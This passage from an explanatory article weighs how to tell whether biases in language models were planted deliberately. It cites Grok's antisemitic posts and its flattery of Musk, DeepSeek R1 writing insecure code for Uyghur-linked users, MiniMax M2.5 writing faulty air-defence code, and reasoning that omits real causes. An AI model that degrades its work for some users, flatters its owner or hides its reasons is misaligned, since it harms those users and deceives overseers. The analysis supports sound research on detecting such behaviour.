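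The July 2025 incident, in which Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, is less straightforward. In its public apology, xAI blamed a software change, separate from the language model, that had been live for 16 hours. It identified instructions that encouraged Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Somebody wrote those instructions on purpose, but none of them mentions Jews. On xAI's account, the group bias would be an unintended side effect of the instructions, much like the one CrowdStrike proposes for DeepSeek.

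Both explanations come from the company responsible, and outsiders had few ways to check them. They are still far more specific than anything known about R1. DeepSeek had not responded to the Post's questions when Tom's Hardware reported on the findings.

### What could show intent?

Suppose one developer trains a model to write insecure code for Uyghurs, and another ends up with exactly the same weights by accident. Every prompt will produce the same distribution of answers from both models. No test of outputs can tell them apart, however large it is, because the difference lies in how the models were made. In terms of probability,

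odds of intent after the test = odds before × P(results if intended) / P(results if accidental)

More data makes a tester surer of the results, but if deliberate and accidental bias would produce those results equally often, the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1. A paired test can therefore establish disparate treatment without showing whether it was deliberate. Some patterns do change the ratio. If a model rejected Peruvians only when a file contained a meaningless string of characters, an accident would be very hard to believe. An accident is much easier to believe if a model writes worse code for a group that its training text constantly disparages.

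Outputs can provide evidence of intent mainly by showing that a bias is specific to one group. Tests on R1 would need to compare groups that matter to Beijing with groups that are equally obscure, disliked or remote but of no interest to it. Booz Allen's Russian versions apply this idea to refusals, but nobody has published an equivalent test for flawed code.

Comparing a model with its base version narrows down when a bias arose. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1's base model, so outsiders could attempt this, although the comparison is harder because a base model completes text and does not reliably follow a system prompt. A gap present only in R1 would suggest that it arose in DeepSeek's later training. It would not show whether DeepSeek intended the gap, since that training could produce one by design or as a side effect.

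The most direct evidence of intent is in the training examples, the guidelines for the people who wrote or rated them, the rules for rewarding answers, and messages about why any of these changed. A batch of examples pairing Uyghur customers with deliberately broken code would nearly prove that its author intended the bias, though the author might be an outside supplier. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so regulators may know more about R1 than any foreign tester does. When a company runs the model as a service, the instructions it gives the model matter just as much. Such instructions cannot explain the R1 results, because CrowdStrike wrote the system prompts itself.

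A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for such records. Booz Allen calls it the most important evidence for detecting this behaviour, and cites a case in which MiniMax M2.5 mentioned a rule against military assistance in its reasoning, then wrote unusually faulty code for an air-defence task. But the rule as quoted covers any military, so it doesn't show hostility to the United States in particular. Reasoning can also omit what affected a decision, as Karvonen and Marks found with résumés.

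The fact that someone benefits from a bias is the weakest evidence of intent, because nearly every bias benefits somebody. Insecure code for Uyghur organisations would help anyone who wanted to spy on them, including people with no influence over the model. Uren notes that in November 2025 Grok insisted that Elon Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk owned the company, which is a reason to ask for the instructions and training data, but the flattery alone does not show that he or anyone else ordered it.
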